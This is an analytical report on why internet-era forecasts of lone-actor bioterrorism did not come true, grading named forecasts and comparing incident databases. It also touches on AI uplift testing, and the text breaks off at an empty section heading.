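# Why internet-era forecasts of lone-actor bioterrorism largely failed to materialize

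## The prediction and the question it leaves

Bioterrorism is terrorism that uses disease-causing microorganisms or toxins produced by living things. Several states built biological weapons in the twentieth century, but *Going Viral* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek, 2022) dates serious concern about terrorists doing the same only to the 1990s. Around 2000, scientists, officials and commentators began to warn more specifically that one person, without the backing of a state or organisation, would soon be able to kill very large numbers of people, because the knowledge was going online and the tools were getting cheap.

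About 25 years later, nobody has done it. The question of why is partly historical, but it now also matters to AI developers, who test whether their models could help someone misuse biology. The results of those tests are hard to interpret without some idea of what held people back before.

### One person in place of a state

Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist at the time, wrote one of the best-known versions of the prediction in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He compared the weapons of the twentieth century with what genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might make possible in the twenty-first. Nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to require large-scale activity. Joy expected the new technologies to require neither large facilities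 nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He also worried that an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can copy itself.

Applied to biology, the argument has four steps. Biological weapons used to be a business for states, because only states had the knowledge, the equipment and the staff. Then the knowledge becomes public and the equipment becomes cheap. So the number of people who could do the work grows from a few government employees to some large share of everyone with a scientific education. And in a group that large, somebody will want to. (The staff have gone missing between the first step and the second. A good deal of the later dispute is about whether an attacker can really do without them.)

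Forecasters often left the last step of their argument unstated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has stated it outright. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a 2026 Transformer article on the AI version of the same fear, quotes him as saying that if many malicious people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

The prediction also has a popular form, which *Lone Wolf Bioterrorists and the Trajectory of Apocalyptic Narratives* (Levontin, Walton and colleagues, 2017), a study of novels about such attackers, presents as a ranking of weapons. One person with a sharp object can kill a few people, with a gun or a vehicle perhaps dozens, with a nuclear device tens of thousands, and with an engineered biological weapon, in theory, millions. The study quotes the writer John Robb on the endpoint of this progression: "the ability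 of one man to declare war on the world and win". The ranking is based on what each weapon could do once it works. Nearly anyone can make a knife work, and the question is how far that is also true of the deadlier weapons.

### The tools spread and the attacks did not follow

The forecasters predicted prices and access well. The first draft of the human genome, published around 2000, came from a $3 billion international project. Two decades later, sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, counts this drop among the headline trends in biotechnology. Training spread as well. Undergraduate teams engineer organisms for iGEM, an annual competition, and amateurs have set up community laboratories. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) reports that one amateur network had more than 2,000 members, though far fewer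 did regular experiments. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) also cites online courses and the biotechnology kits that companies market to high-school students. The United States alone now produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer.

Biological attacks stayed extremely rare. The Global Terrorism Database, a catalogue of terrorist events, has more than 200,000 entries for 1970 to 2019, and Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek found biological weapons in 38 of them, or 0.02 percent. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a government laboratory, sent the letters. Ivins died before prosecutors filed any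 charge, and some doubt about the finding persists. If the department was right, the one fatal attack was the work of a single person, but that person was a career specialist with access to a government laboratory rather than an amateur with an internet connection.

The puzzle is a little less stark than it looks, because "the tools spread" can mean that biology became cheaper and more open, or that it became easier for a beginner. The forecasters were right about the first, but the second is disputed. Falling sequencing prices show how cheaply a laboratory can read DNA, but they are much weaker evidence of what a beginner can do at the bench. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that professional researchers were still struggling with every stage of work that enthusiasts described as easy. They report a comparison with aircraft, which engineers assemble systematically from well-understood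 parts but which members of the public still cannot build and fly.

### Recipes and cooks

A **lone actor** is a person who plans and carries out an attack without the direction or material help of a group. Someone who works from published instructions still counts as acting alone. Definitions vary, which affects how many cases are counted. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, includes very small groups under "lone wolf", as do Levontin and colleagues. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek separate lone actors from small cells and formal organisations, and put the rogue scientist or insider in a category of their own. That last category seems useful, because an insider can act alone but has access to a laboratory that other lone actors lack.

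A **mass-casualty attack** is one that kills or injures many people. What counts as "many" is a convention, so anyone counting such attacks must first choose a threshold. Ackerman and Jacome reserve the term "weapon of mass destruction" for harm greater than that of all but the largest conventional attacks. Rees once made a public bet with a threshold of one million casualties. The 2001 letters killed five people and made 17 others gravely ill, which would pass a threshold of twenty casualties but fall far short of the other two.

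**Explicit knowledge** is knowledge that people can write down and pass on as text, data or pictures, such as a recipe. **Tacit knowledge** includes the cook's sense of how the dough should feel, what a sauce looks like just before it splits, and what to do when it does. Jefferson and colleagues describe it as skill that people cannot readily codify and so acquire by practice or by watching someone skilled, usually over a long time. They cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". The boundary between the two can shift. A good video captures things that a cookbook leaves out, and there are several kinds of tacit knowledge, some of which are easier to pass on than others. Still, the distinction begins to explain why the forecasts largely failed, since the knowledge that the internet spread so widely was mostly explicit.

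**Uplift** is how much better a person performs with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. If twenty of a hundred beginners manage to make a soufflé using the internet, and thirty of another hundred manage it using the internet and an AI model, the uplift is ten percentage points. The uplift would look much larger if the comparison group had no instructions at all, so the figure means little unless the reader knows the comparison. A test of uplift also needs participants to actually bake, because a model that answers every written question about soufflés correctly may not enable a beginner to make one.

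### The risk chain

Terrorism analysts commonly treat a threat as intent combined with capability. For biological attacks, it helps to break this down further into a **risk chain**, the series of conditions from intent to harm that must all hold for an attack to succeed.

A person must first want to kill or injure a great many people, and few do. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, thinks the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people are busy and have no wish to do it. Even some terrorists who used biological agents wanted to cause disruption or fear, which did not require mass death.

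The person must then choose biology over other weapons. Olvera, who interviewed practitioners with long laboratory experience, argues that people who want to do harm still weigh drawbacks against benefits, and that for almost any real objective a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more controllable. Next they must obtain what they need and succeed at the work, possibly after repeated failures. They must stay undetected throughout. Finally, the attack must cause harm at scale. An attack that made four people ill would be a serious crime, but not the kind of event the forecasters had in mind.

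Failure at any one of these links is enough to prevent the attack. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson built a simple mathematical model of such a chain and found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the chance of success depends mostly on the hardest one. Making an easy step easier therefore changes very little. If finding information was never the hardest part, the internet could have made it nearly effortless without causing any more attacks. But in the same model, as the number of necessary steps falls, less capable people, who are far more numerous, can quickly overtake capable ones as the likely source of an attack.

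A chain is a simplification, of course. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, divides the process into a planning phase and a physical phase, and notes that in real life the steps can repeat, run backwards or come in a different order. People who fail can sometimes try again. Nor are the links independent of one another: the training that makes someone capable also tends to come with a salary, colleagues and something to lose. (It can also come with access, as the Ivins case suggests.)

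The absence of attacks does not show which link in the chain prevented them. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history, which makes it very hard to say whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. Cybercrime researchers can compare a huge number of successes and failures, but explanations for the lack of bioattacks have to rely on a few cases, evidence about how people learn laboratory work, and, more recently, experiments.

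### Possible, likely, and by when

People who discuss these forecasts often conflate three claims: that a mass-casualty attack by a lone actor was *possible*, that it was *likely*, and that it would happen *by a certain date*. The second claim is meaningful only as a probability over a stated period.

Rees bet that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side. Because the bet has a threshold and a deadline, we can say what would settle it, but it covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is not quite a claim about lone actors.

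In the article they later wrote together, Pinker and Rees both accept that nobody can rule out a deliberate release. Pinker argues that one is unlikely because few people want senseless destruction, fewer still have the skill and discipline to carry it out, and mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance tend to wreck complicated plots. Rees replies that rare extreme events dominate the total risk, so even one success is too many. They can both be right, because even a small probability of a million deaths may well justify a great deal of precaution.

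Twenty-five years without an attack refute any forecast of one by a date that has since passed, but they are hardly evidence against the claim that an attack is possible. How much they count against a claim that an attack is likely depends on the probability claimed. Righetti puts the chance of a lone-wolf attack causing an epidemic, before AI systems become much more capable helpers, at about 0.15 percent a year, with a range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If the central figure had applied for all twenty-five years, the chance of at least one such attack would have been just under 4 percent, so the lack of one is what we would expect. At 10 percent a year, the chance would have been about 93 percent, so the lack of an attack counts against an estimate that high.

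Many warnings were too vague to sort this way. Righetti cites an earlier complaint that much of the terrorism literature consists of "rather vague and imprecise predictions". Jefferson and colleagues found that people discussing synthetic biology in public similarly tended to present speculative scenarios as realities of the present or near future. A scientist shows that something could be done, an official says it could be done soon, and a newspaper reports it as inevitable. The claim about timing has mostly failed, along with the higher estimates of likelihood, but the claim about possibility, which was the weakest of the three, has not.

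### Three explanations

One explanation for the gap between the forecasts and what happened is that the internet gave people instructions but not the skill to carry them out. Another is that few people tried or got far, because those who want mass harm nearly always prefer other weapons and the police caught some of the rest. The third is that the warnings were early, and the barriers were falling all along but more slowly than the forecasters thought.

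These explanations can all be partly true, since they concern different steps toward an attack and different periods. But they have different implications for the future. If lack of skill was the barrier, AI that teaches the skill is a serious change. If hardly anyone was trying, such AI matters much less, unless it also makes biology more attractive to people who would otherwise have used a gun, or makes biological plots harder for the police to notice. If the warnings were merely early, the years with few attacks are a poor guide to the coming ones, with or without AI.

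## What was forecast, by whom, and how it turned out

Many of the bioterrorism warnings of the 2000s could not be proved wrong because they lacked a date, a threshold or both, though people tend to remember them as failed predictions. A stated probability also helps in judging a forecast, since it shows how wrong the forecaster was. For this report, the forecast must also be about lone actors, because a warning about al-Qaeda or a hostile state tells us little about the threat from one person working alone.

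### From Joy to Amodei

Joy's essay, published in *Wired* in April 2000, described who might carry out an attack but gave no date or probability for one. He thought the new dangers were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups" and coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for them. The Register (2000) called the essay a landmark and "scary stuff". Joy did give a date for computers, expecting machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day by 2030, but he didn't need a date for an attack to argue that scientists should give up certain lines of research.

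Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, came much closer to a real forecast. In 2002 he registered the prediction of a million casualties by 2020 that later became his bet with Pinker. He made a stronger version of it in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), where the event kills a million people, whereas "casualties" can include people who fall ill and recover. The book's better-known estimate, that civilisation has no better than an even chance of surviving the century, covers every kind of catastrophe and runs to 2100.

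The CIA's short unclassified paper *The Darker Bioweapons Future* (November 2003) summarised the views of a panel of life scientists. The panel warned that the effects of some engineered agents could be "worse than any disease known to man". The paper mostly discussed what biotechnology would make possible and how hard that would be for intelligence agencies to notice. It did not single out lone actors, estimate the odds of an attack, or give a date by which to expect one.

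In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, polled 85 specialists in security and non-proliferation on the chances of various attacks somewhere in the world. Their average estimate for a biological attack within ten years was about 33 percent. No major biological attack had occurred by 2015, but the estimate implied a two-in-three chance of no attack, so it would be unfair to call it simply wrong.

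The **Brier score**, a standard way to grade such answers, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 33 percent for something that did not happen scores 0.33², or about 0.11. Lugar's experts therefore did better than someone with no opinion, who would have answered 50 percent and scored 0.25, but much worse than a confident sceptic, who might have answered 2 percent and scored 0.0004. One outcome is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, though, and the survey question was not specifically about lone actors.

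Later that year Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a *New York Times* article, *Recipe for Destruction*, attacking scientists' decision to publish the genetic sequence of a virus behind a historic pandemic. They called the sequence "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction". This is the recipe argument in its purest form, and it too gives no date or probability. The two wanted a change in publication policy and a very large research programme on defences.

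The boldest official forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had set up under former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In its report, *World at Risk*, the commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. The commissioners thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. They had mainly terrorist organisations in mind, and they did not expect amateurs to be able to make such a weapon. They advised the government to worry more about biologists becoming terrorists than about terrorists learning biology. That concern is closer to the Ivins case than to anything Joy described.

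The commission gave a date and a rough probability but was vague about what would count. On the ordinary reading its forecast was wrong, with a Brier score of at least 0.25. A determined defender could claim it came true, because in April 2013 a man in Mississippi posted letters containing a toxin to President Obama and a senator, and US criminal law defines a weapon of mass destruction so broadly that the letters might qualify. Nobody died, and hardly anyone who read the report in 2008 would have had such an attack in mind.

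Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, published *Strategic Terrorism* in 2013. He wrote that for the first time "a small group can be as lethal as the largest superpower", and that such a group could kill millions and conceivably billions. He was describing stateless groups, which may be tiny, rather than lone actors. His claim is about what is possible, so the years without such an attack don't refute it.

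Bill Gates told the Munich Security Conference in February 2017 that the next epidemic could begin "on the computer screen of a terrorist". He also cited epidemiologists who saw a reasonable probability, within ten to fifteen years, of a fast-moving airborne outbreak that could kill more than 30 million people in under a year. That estimate covered outbreaks from any source, and Gates gave no separate odds for terrorism. A pandemic arrived within three years. It was smaller than the one he described, and if it was natural, it is not evidence for or against his warning about terrorism.

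The last of these forecasts already belongs to the AI period. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps towards a biological weapon required knowledge people could not find through a search engine or in textbooks. AI models could supply part of it, he said, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put safeguards in place, and that many more actors would then have the technical capability for a large-scale attack. That window closed in July 2026. His forecast concerned what models would be able to do, so counting attacks can't settle it. (In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help of this kind. "Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "fills in all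 the missing pieces".)

| Forecast | Attacker | Deadline | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | Individuals or small groups | None | None | Impossible to score |
| Rees, 2002–2003 | Individuals and groups, plus accidents | End of 2020 | None stated | No such attack; accident half in dispute |
| CIA panel, 2003 | Not specified | None | None | Impossible to score |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Not specified | 2015 | About 33% | No major attack; Brier score 0.11 |
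| Kurzweil and Joy, 2005 | Terrorists in general | None | None | Impossible to score |
| Graham-Talent, 2008 | Terrorists, with any weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Over 50%, unless the world acted | Wrong on the ordinary reading; Brier score 0.25 or worse |
| Myhrvold, 2013 | Small stateless groups | None | None | Impossible to score |
| Gates, 2017 | A terrorist, or nature | 2027 to 2032 | "Reasonable", for all causes together | A pandemic came; no sign of the terrorist |
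| Amodei, 2023 | Many more actors, unspecified | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Substantial risk", without safeguards | A forecast of capability; attacks can't settle it |

Five of the nine were not specifically about lone actors: the CIA paper, the Lugar survey, the 2005 article, the Graham-Talent report and Myhrvold's essay. Gates imagined a single terrorist but gave odds only for pandemics in general, and Amodei did not say whether his actors would work alone. Joy clearly meant individuals but set no deadline. Only Rees specified individuals, a threshold and a date, but he included accidents as well as deliberate attacks. None of these famous warnings was therefore a clean forecast of lone-actor bioterrorism, though the internet era produced many warnings about it.

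### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Rees posted his prediction on Long Bets, a website where people bet money on claims about the future. A single event had to cause all the casualties within a six-month period that began before 2021. Casualties included people who needed hospital treatment. By bioerror, Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack.

Rees based his forecast on the number of people who would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, which he put at thousands and perhaps millions by 2020. He worried about organised groups, but also about "individual weirdos with the mindset of the people who now design computer viruses", as quoted by Ridley. He expected governments to enforce any controls about as well as they enforce the drug laws. Rees, who describes himself as a non-expert on the subject, says some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more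 likely than he did.

Rees's argument relies heavily on a comparison with computer viruses, which has to hold for both motive and capability. It works well for motive, since plenty of people did write destructive programs just for mischief. It is much weaker for capability, because a programmer can test a program in seconds and copy it perfectly for free.

Steven Pinker bet $400 against the prediction in 2017, fifteen years after it was made. He had just written two books documenting long-run declines in violence and disease. He argued that few capable people wish for senseless destruction and, from base rates, that an extreme and specific kind of event is unlikely if it has never happened before. He thought intelligent people believed otherwise because scenarios that are easy to imagine seem probable, and because "moral market forces" favor pessimists, who look serious and responsible, over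 optimists, who look complacent. He also cited several predicted catastrophes that never happened, including the Y2K computer bug.

Pinker conceded that pandemics and wars have a thick tail, meaning that enormous events are unlikely but not astronomically so. This somewhat weakens the base-rate argument, because if the largest event in a series can dwarf all the earlier ones, a short history without a catastrophe is only modest evidence that the risk is low.

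The stakes are only a rough guide to how confident each man was. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, by Gwern, explains that the site requires even odds, with each side putting up the same amount and the winnings going to charity. Taken at face value, the bet implies that Rees thought the event more likely than not and Pinker thought it less likely than not. But Pinker would have made the same bet whether he put the chance at 40 percent or one in ten thousand.

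Nobody doubts that Covid-19 passed the threshold. Ridley, a science writer who thinks the virus probably came from a laboratory in Wuhan, counts at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The cause is disputed, and the winner depends on it. Rees won if the virus escaped from a laboratory, which would make it a bioerror, and Pinker won if the pandemic was natural.

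Rees and Pinker discussed the bet by email in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, so Pinker could have asked for his money, but they agreed at once to wait. By the time they wrote about the bet in June, the laboratory hypothesis had gained support and President Biden had given the intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. They warned that they might never be able to settle the bet.

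In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Otherwise Pinker would win. Ridley went through the list shortly before the deadline and found that no agency on it had endorsed the leak theory or looked likely to. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. He expected Pinker to win because of "bureaucratic inertia".

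On those terms, Pinker should have won the bet at the end of 2024. As of late 2026, neither he nor Rees seems to have publicly confirmed that it is settled, and the scientific question remains open either way. The settlement rule had made the outcome depend on what health agencies would be willing to say rather than on the biology. Pinker told Ridley that he would probably win, but in the same exchange he put the probability of a laboratory leak, which would make Rees right, at 0.6. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

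An UnHerd essay on the unsettled bet argued that if Covid was a bioerror, it would be wise to listen more to people like Rees and less to people like Pinker. That seems reasonable for laboratory safety, but it does not apply to terrorism, because the dispute over the bet does not depend on anyone having released the virus on purpose. If Rees had bet on bioterror alone, he would undisputedly have lost by mid-2021.

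### The charge that the forecasts were badly made

Well before the deadlines passed, some critics faulted the forecasts, partly for their methods and partly for the motives behind them.

The main objection to the forecasters' method is that they reasoned from technology alone. John Seely Brown, then a senior scientist at Xerox, raised it almost immediately. In *The Invisible Future*, he grants that Joy is no Luddite but objects that Joy treats technology as advancing rapidly while society stays the same. Institutions, laws and habits also change, often in response to the danger itself, and Joy was part of such a response.

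Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies assess weapons, developed the objection into a general critique in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). She argued that American assessments share a "biotech revolution" frame. An analyst using this frame sees a technique get faster and cheaper, assumes that it will spread to more people and work equally well for them, and concludes that the threat has grown accordingly. The analyst never has to examine an actual laboratory, who works in it, or how they became able to do the work. Vogel proposed studying those things. Her critique fits the forecasts in the table fairly well. Joy, the CIA panel and Myhrvold all inferred what attackers would be able to do from what science would allow, and said little about the attackers themselves.

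Vivid stories made the gap easier to miss. In 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about a lone scientist who attacks New York, and asked officials how realistic it was. A detailed story feels more plausible than a bare statement, but each added detail makes it less probable because every detail has to come true. Pinker's remark about imaginable scenarios applies here, and Levontin and colleagues found that the lone bioterrorist was a stock character in fiction.

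In a 2005 monograph for the US Army War College, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg wrote that the risk of bioterrorism had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" for a decade. He criticised statistics padded with hoaxes, predictions nobody could have grounds for, inflated estimates of consequences, and the habit of assuming that terrorists could produce agents that took experienced professionals to make. He also described institutes, programmes and conferences that had an interest in sustaining the alarm.

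It is hard to prove that officials exaggerated the threat deliberately, but even sincere officials will issue too many warnings. They may lose their careers if they fail to warn of an attack that happens, while they lose nothing by warning of one that never comes, and may gain a budget. Of the nine forecasters or groups in the table, only Rees agreed to pay anything, $400, if he was wrong.

False alarms also do harm, which Leitenberg thought his colleagues were ignoring. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on an abandoned computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. If he was right, the warnings helped create some of the interest they described.

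The critics Leitenberg, Vogel and Pinker did not publish probabilities either, though one might infer something about Pinker's from his side of an even-odds bet. Any list like the one above is also somewhat skewed, because people remember alarming forecasts better than dull ones. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, made a sound but undramatic judgement in 1999 that terrorists would face serious technical difficulties in mounting a large chemical or biological attack.

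### Warnings that are meant to be wrong

Many of the forecasters would object to this scoring because they meant their forecasts as warnings rather than probability estimates, and hoped to be wrong. Rees says he fervently hoped to lose his bet. The Graham-Talent commission made its forecast conditional for the same reason, saying that an attack was more likely than not unless governments acted. In their view, if governments acted and no attack came, the warning had worked.

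This argument has some merit. Pinker counts Y2K among the failed doomsday predictions, but many of the engineers who repaired software in the late 1990s think their repairs prevented the disaster. A warning can also be worth acting on when the predicted event is unlikely. Spending $1 billion to guard against a $1 trillion loss pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. So the commission's spending recommendations could have been sensible even if its estimate of "more likely than not" was far too high.

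This defence can justify the decision to warn, but it doesn't make the stated likelihood any less wrong. It can also excuse any warning, because whenever a disaster doesn't happen, someone can say the warning prevented it. One check is whether people did what the forecaster asked. In January 2010, thirteen months after its report, the Graham-Talent commission gave the US government an F for its ability to respond rapidly to a biological attack. The government did spend heavily on biodefence in those years, so the warnings had some effect. But by the commission's own account, the government had not taken the urgent action it called for, so the absence of an attack counts against the forecast.

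A forecast can prompt action and still be clear. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* covers events before 1 January 2030 and requires an engineered organism that causes widespread disease, so in 2030 people will be able to tell who was right. Like Rees's bet, it counts accidents as well as attacks, and it also counts attacks by states, so it too will be a poor guide to lone actors.

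### The warning in October 2026

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave the most prominent recent version of the warning in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. He said AI could "change the stakes" on bioweapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He named terrorists developing bioweapons, or even creating new pathogens, as the greatest concern about the misuse of AI (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026).

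He said the potential had not yet been realised, according to CNN's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), but he worried that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments did not put effective guardrails around the technology. MI5 had already caught would-be attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack, but he did not describe those cases as biological. He also announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre.

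"Low sophistication actors" need not be alone, but McCallum had said a year earlier that his counter-terrorism teams mostly dealt with individuals or small groups rather than established networks (BBC, *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*). An agency with that caseload would naturally worry more about help for unskilled people than about help for an organisation that could recruit a biologist.

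Recent warnings still have some of the old faults. McCallum gave no date or probability, so nobody will be able to score his warning in 2036, just as nobody can score Joy's now. Outside commentators can also blur different kinds of capability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) says AI in the wrong hands has the power to "create, destroy, and infect", and cites a fake newsreader generated by Islamic State supporters as evidence of AI's low barriers to entry. AI makes it easy to produce a propaganda video, but that tells us very little about what it lets people do in biology.

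The warning has changed, though. Joy thought knowledge alone would be enough, and that it was already spreading to everyone. McCallum, like Amodei before him, worries about people who have had the internet all their adult lives and still can't do the work. He expects AI to give them that ability. This claim is narrower than Joy's, and researchers can test it without waiting for an attack.

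## What the incident record shows

Published totals of biological incidents outside war range from 33 to 269. The compilers mostly agree about what happened but differ over what to count. Someone who mails harmless powder and calls it anthrax may frighten an office and close a building without ever having handled a biological agent. Such a hoax should be included in a count of threats but not in a count of attacks carried out.

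### What goes into a count

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), from the US National Defense University, is the widest count. It covers every public allegation Carus could find that terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had used, acquired, threatened to use or taken an interest in biological agents since 1900. A 2001 revision runs to the end of 2000, shortly before the anthrax letters. Carus looked into 269 cases and could confirm 180. Only 21 of the confirmed cases involved using an agent or trying to. In another 12, someone acquired an agent but didn't use it, in 10 someone showed an interest, and the remaining 137 were threats or hoaxes.

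The count rises sharply in the 1990s, which account for 153 of those 180 cases, partly because of hoaxes. In more than half of the 153, nobody knows who was responsible, and nearly all of these unsolved cases are anthrax hoaxes. Bioterrorism was in the news by then, and a hoax required little beyond having heard of it.

The totals also depend on which motives are counted. Carus calls a case bioterrorism if the perpetrator has a political, religious or other ideological aim, and biocrime if the aim is personal, such as revenge or money. Of the 21 cases of use or attempted use, 16 were biocrimes. Terrorism databases leave out such cases. These cases are still useful for judging what one person can do, because a poisoner faces much the same practical problems whatever the motive.

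Some compilers treat toxins as biological weapons and others as chemical ones, which makes a large difference to the count. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) records 123 biological events between 1990 and 2020, and 51 of them involved the same plant toxin. Unlike a virus or a bacterium, a toxin cannot multiply or pass from person to person, so it cannot start the epidemic that Joy and Rees had in mind.

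Finally, a compiler has to decide how far a plot must get to count as an incident. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has built databases that set different thresholds. Its Global Terrorism Database includes failed attacks but leaves out threats, conspiracies and planning. According to *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020*, perpetrators literally had to be "out the door". START's POICN database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents by non-state actors, also includes plots and possession. It held 107 bioterrorist incidents as of its 2017 update. The later START database that Tin and colleagues used also includes planned and threatened violence, and its coders record the weapon the attacker intended to use rather than the one he ended up with.

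### Incidents, casualties and individuals

Even researchers who search the same database can get different totals. Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek found 38 biological entries in the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2019, while Ciottone, Sabeti and Tin (2022) found 33 for the same years.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Biological incidents | Deaths | Injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
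| Carus, confirmed cases | 1900–2000 | Crime and terrorism, from interest and hoaxes to use | 180 | 10 | 871 |
| POICN | 1990 to the 2017 update | Terrorism, including plots | 107 | No total available | No total available |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Terrorism, including plots and threats | 123 | 19 | 59 |
| Ciottone and colleagues | 1970–2019 | Terrorist attacks and failed attempts only | 33 | 9 | 806 |

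The number of recorded injuries depends mostly on whether the count includes 1984. That year the Rajneeshees, a religious group with a commune in Oregon, carried out the largest bioterrorist attack on record, making an estimated 751 people ill in the hope of keeping them from voting in a local election. About 45 were hospitalized, and everyone survived.

The death counts are harder to reconcile. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 risk assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone. Tin and colleagues count 19 deaths, 14 more than the letters caused, but do not list them individually. Part of the gap may arise because they count an event involving both chemical and biological agents under both headings. By either count, decades of bioterrorism killed fewer people worldwide than many single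 bombings have.

Most incidents hurt nobody. Carus reports casualties in 17 of his 21 cases of use, and those 17 are about 9 percent of the confirmed cases. He gives the number as 20 in another passage, but only 17 fits his finding that just one of the five terrorist groups that used or tried to use an agent is known to have harmed people. In the 2015 assessment, one terrorist incident in 42 was fatal, or about 2 percent.

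The share of incidents carried out by individuals is hard to determine. Ciottone and colleagues write that the vast majority of reported attacks occurred in the United States "by a single suspected perpetrator". This probably refers to one man, the suspect in the 2001 letters, because the Global Terrorism Database lists attacks in different places as separate incidents, so one person mailing letters can account for many entries. If so, the statement does not show that most bioterrorists act alone. In POICN, about 17 percent of the biological incidents had an idiosyncratic motive, such as a private grudge or a delusion, and the perpetrators were mainly lone actors. Because that figure classifies incidents by motive, it omits lone actors who had an ideology.

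Carus's older cases show that individuals could kill with biological agents long before the internet. His seven fatal cases were murders with one to three victims each. They account for ten deaths, nine of them before 1940, and he names a single perpetrator in six of the seven. The largest individual case in his survey involved a Japanese physician in the 1960s who infected an estimated 66 people, apparently out of anger at his treatment during his medical training. If the threshold is fifty casualties and the whole series counts as one attack, a lone actor had already carried out a mass-casualty attack decades before anyone forecast one, though the forecasters obviously meant something much bigger.

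Carus found that in every case where someone fell ill, the perpetrator had at least basic scientific or medical training. His cases end in 2000, when relatively few people had been online for long, so they cannot show what the internet changed.

### Beside guns, bombs and vehicles

In the Global Terrorism Database, bombings and armed assaults each killed more than 150,000 people between 1970 and 2017. Biological attacks killed nine in roughly the same period. Much of that difference is because bombings and armed assaults were far more common, and many of the people who carried them out belonged to insurgent armies.

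Attacks by one person are a fairer comparison. In 2011 a Norwegian extremist killed 77 people in a day, eight with a bomb and the rest with guns. A man with a lorry killed 86 in Nice in 2016. Gunmen killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando that year and 51 at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, and a driver killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Few of these attackers had unusual training. The deadliest biological attack by an individual in the same quarter-century killed five, and the suspect was a specialist with decades of experience.

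Biological events have also killed fewer people on average than chemical ones. Tin and colleagues found 965 deaths in 434 chemical events, or 2.2 per event, against 0.15 per biological event. Threats and abandoned plots lower both averages, perhaps by different amounts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the record of lone attacks is the reverse of the popular ranking of weapons, which puts an engineered organism far above a gun or a vehicle.

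### The anthrax letters

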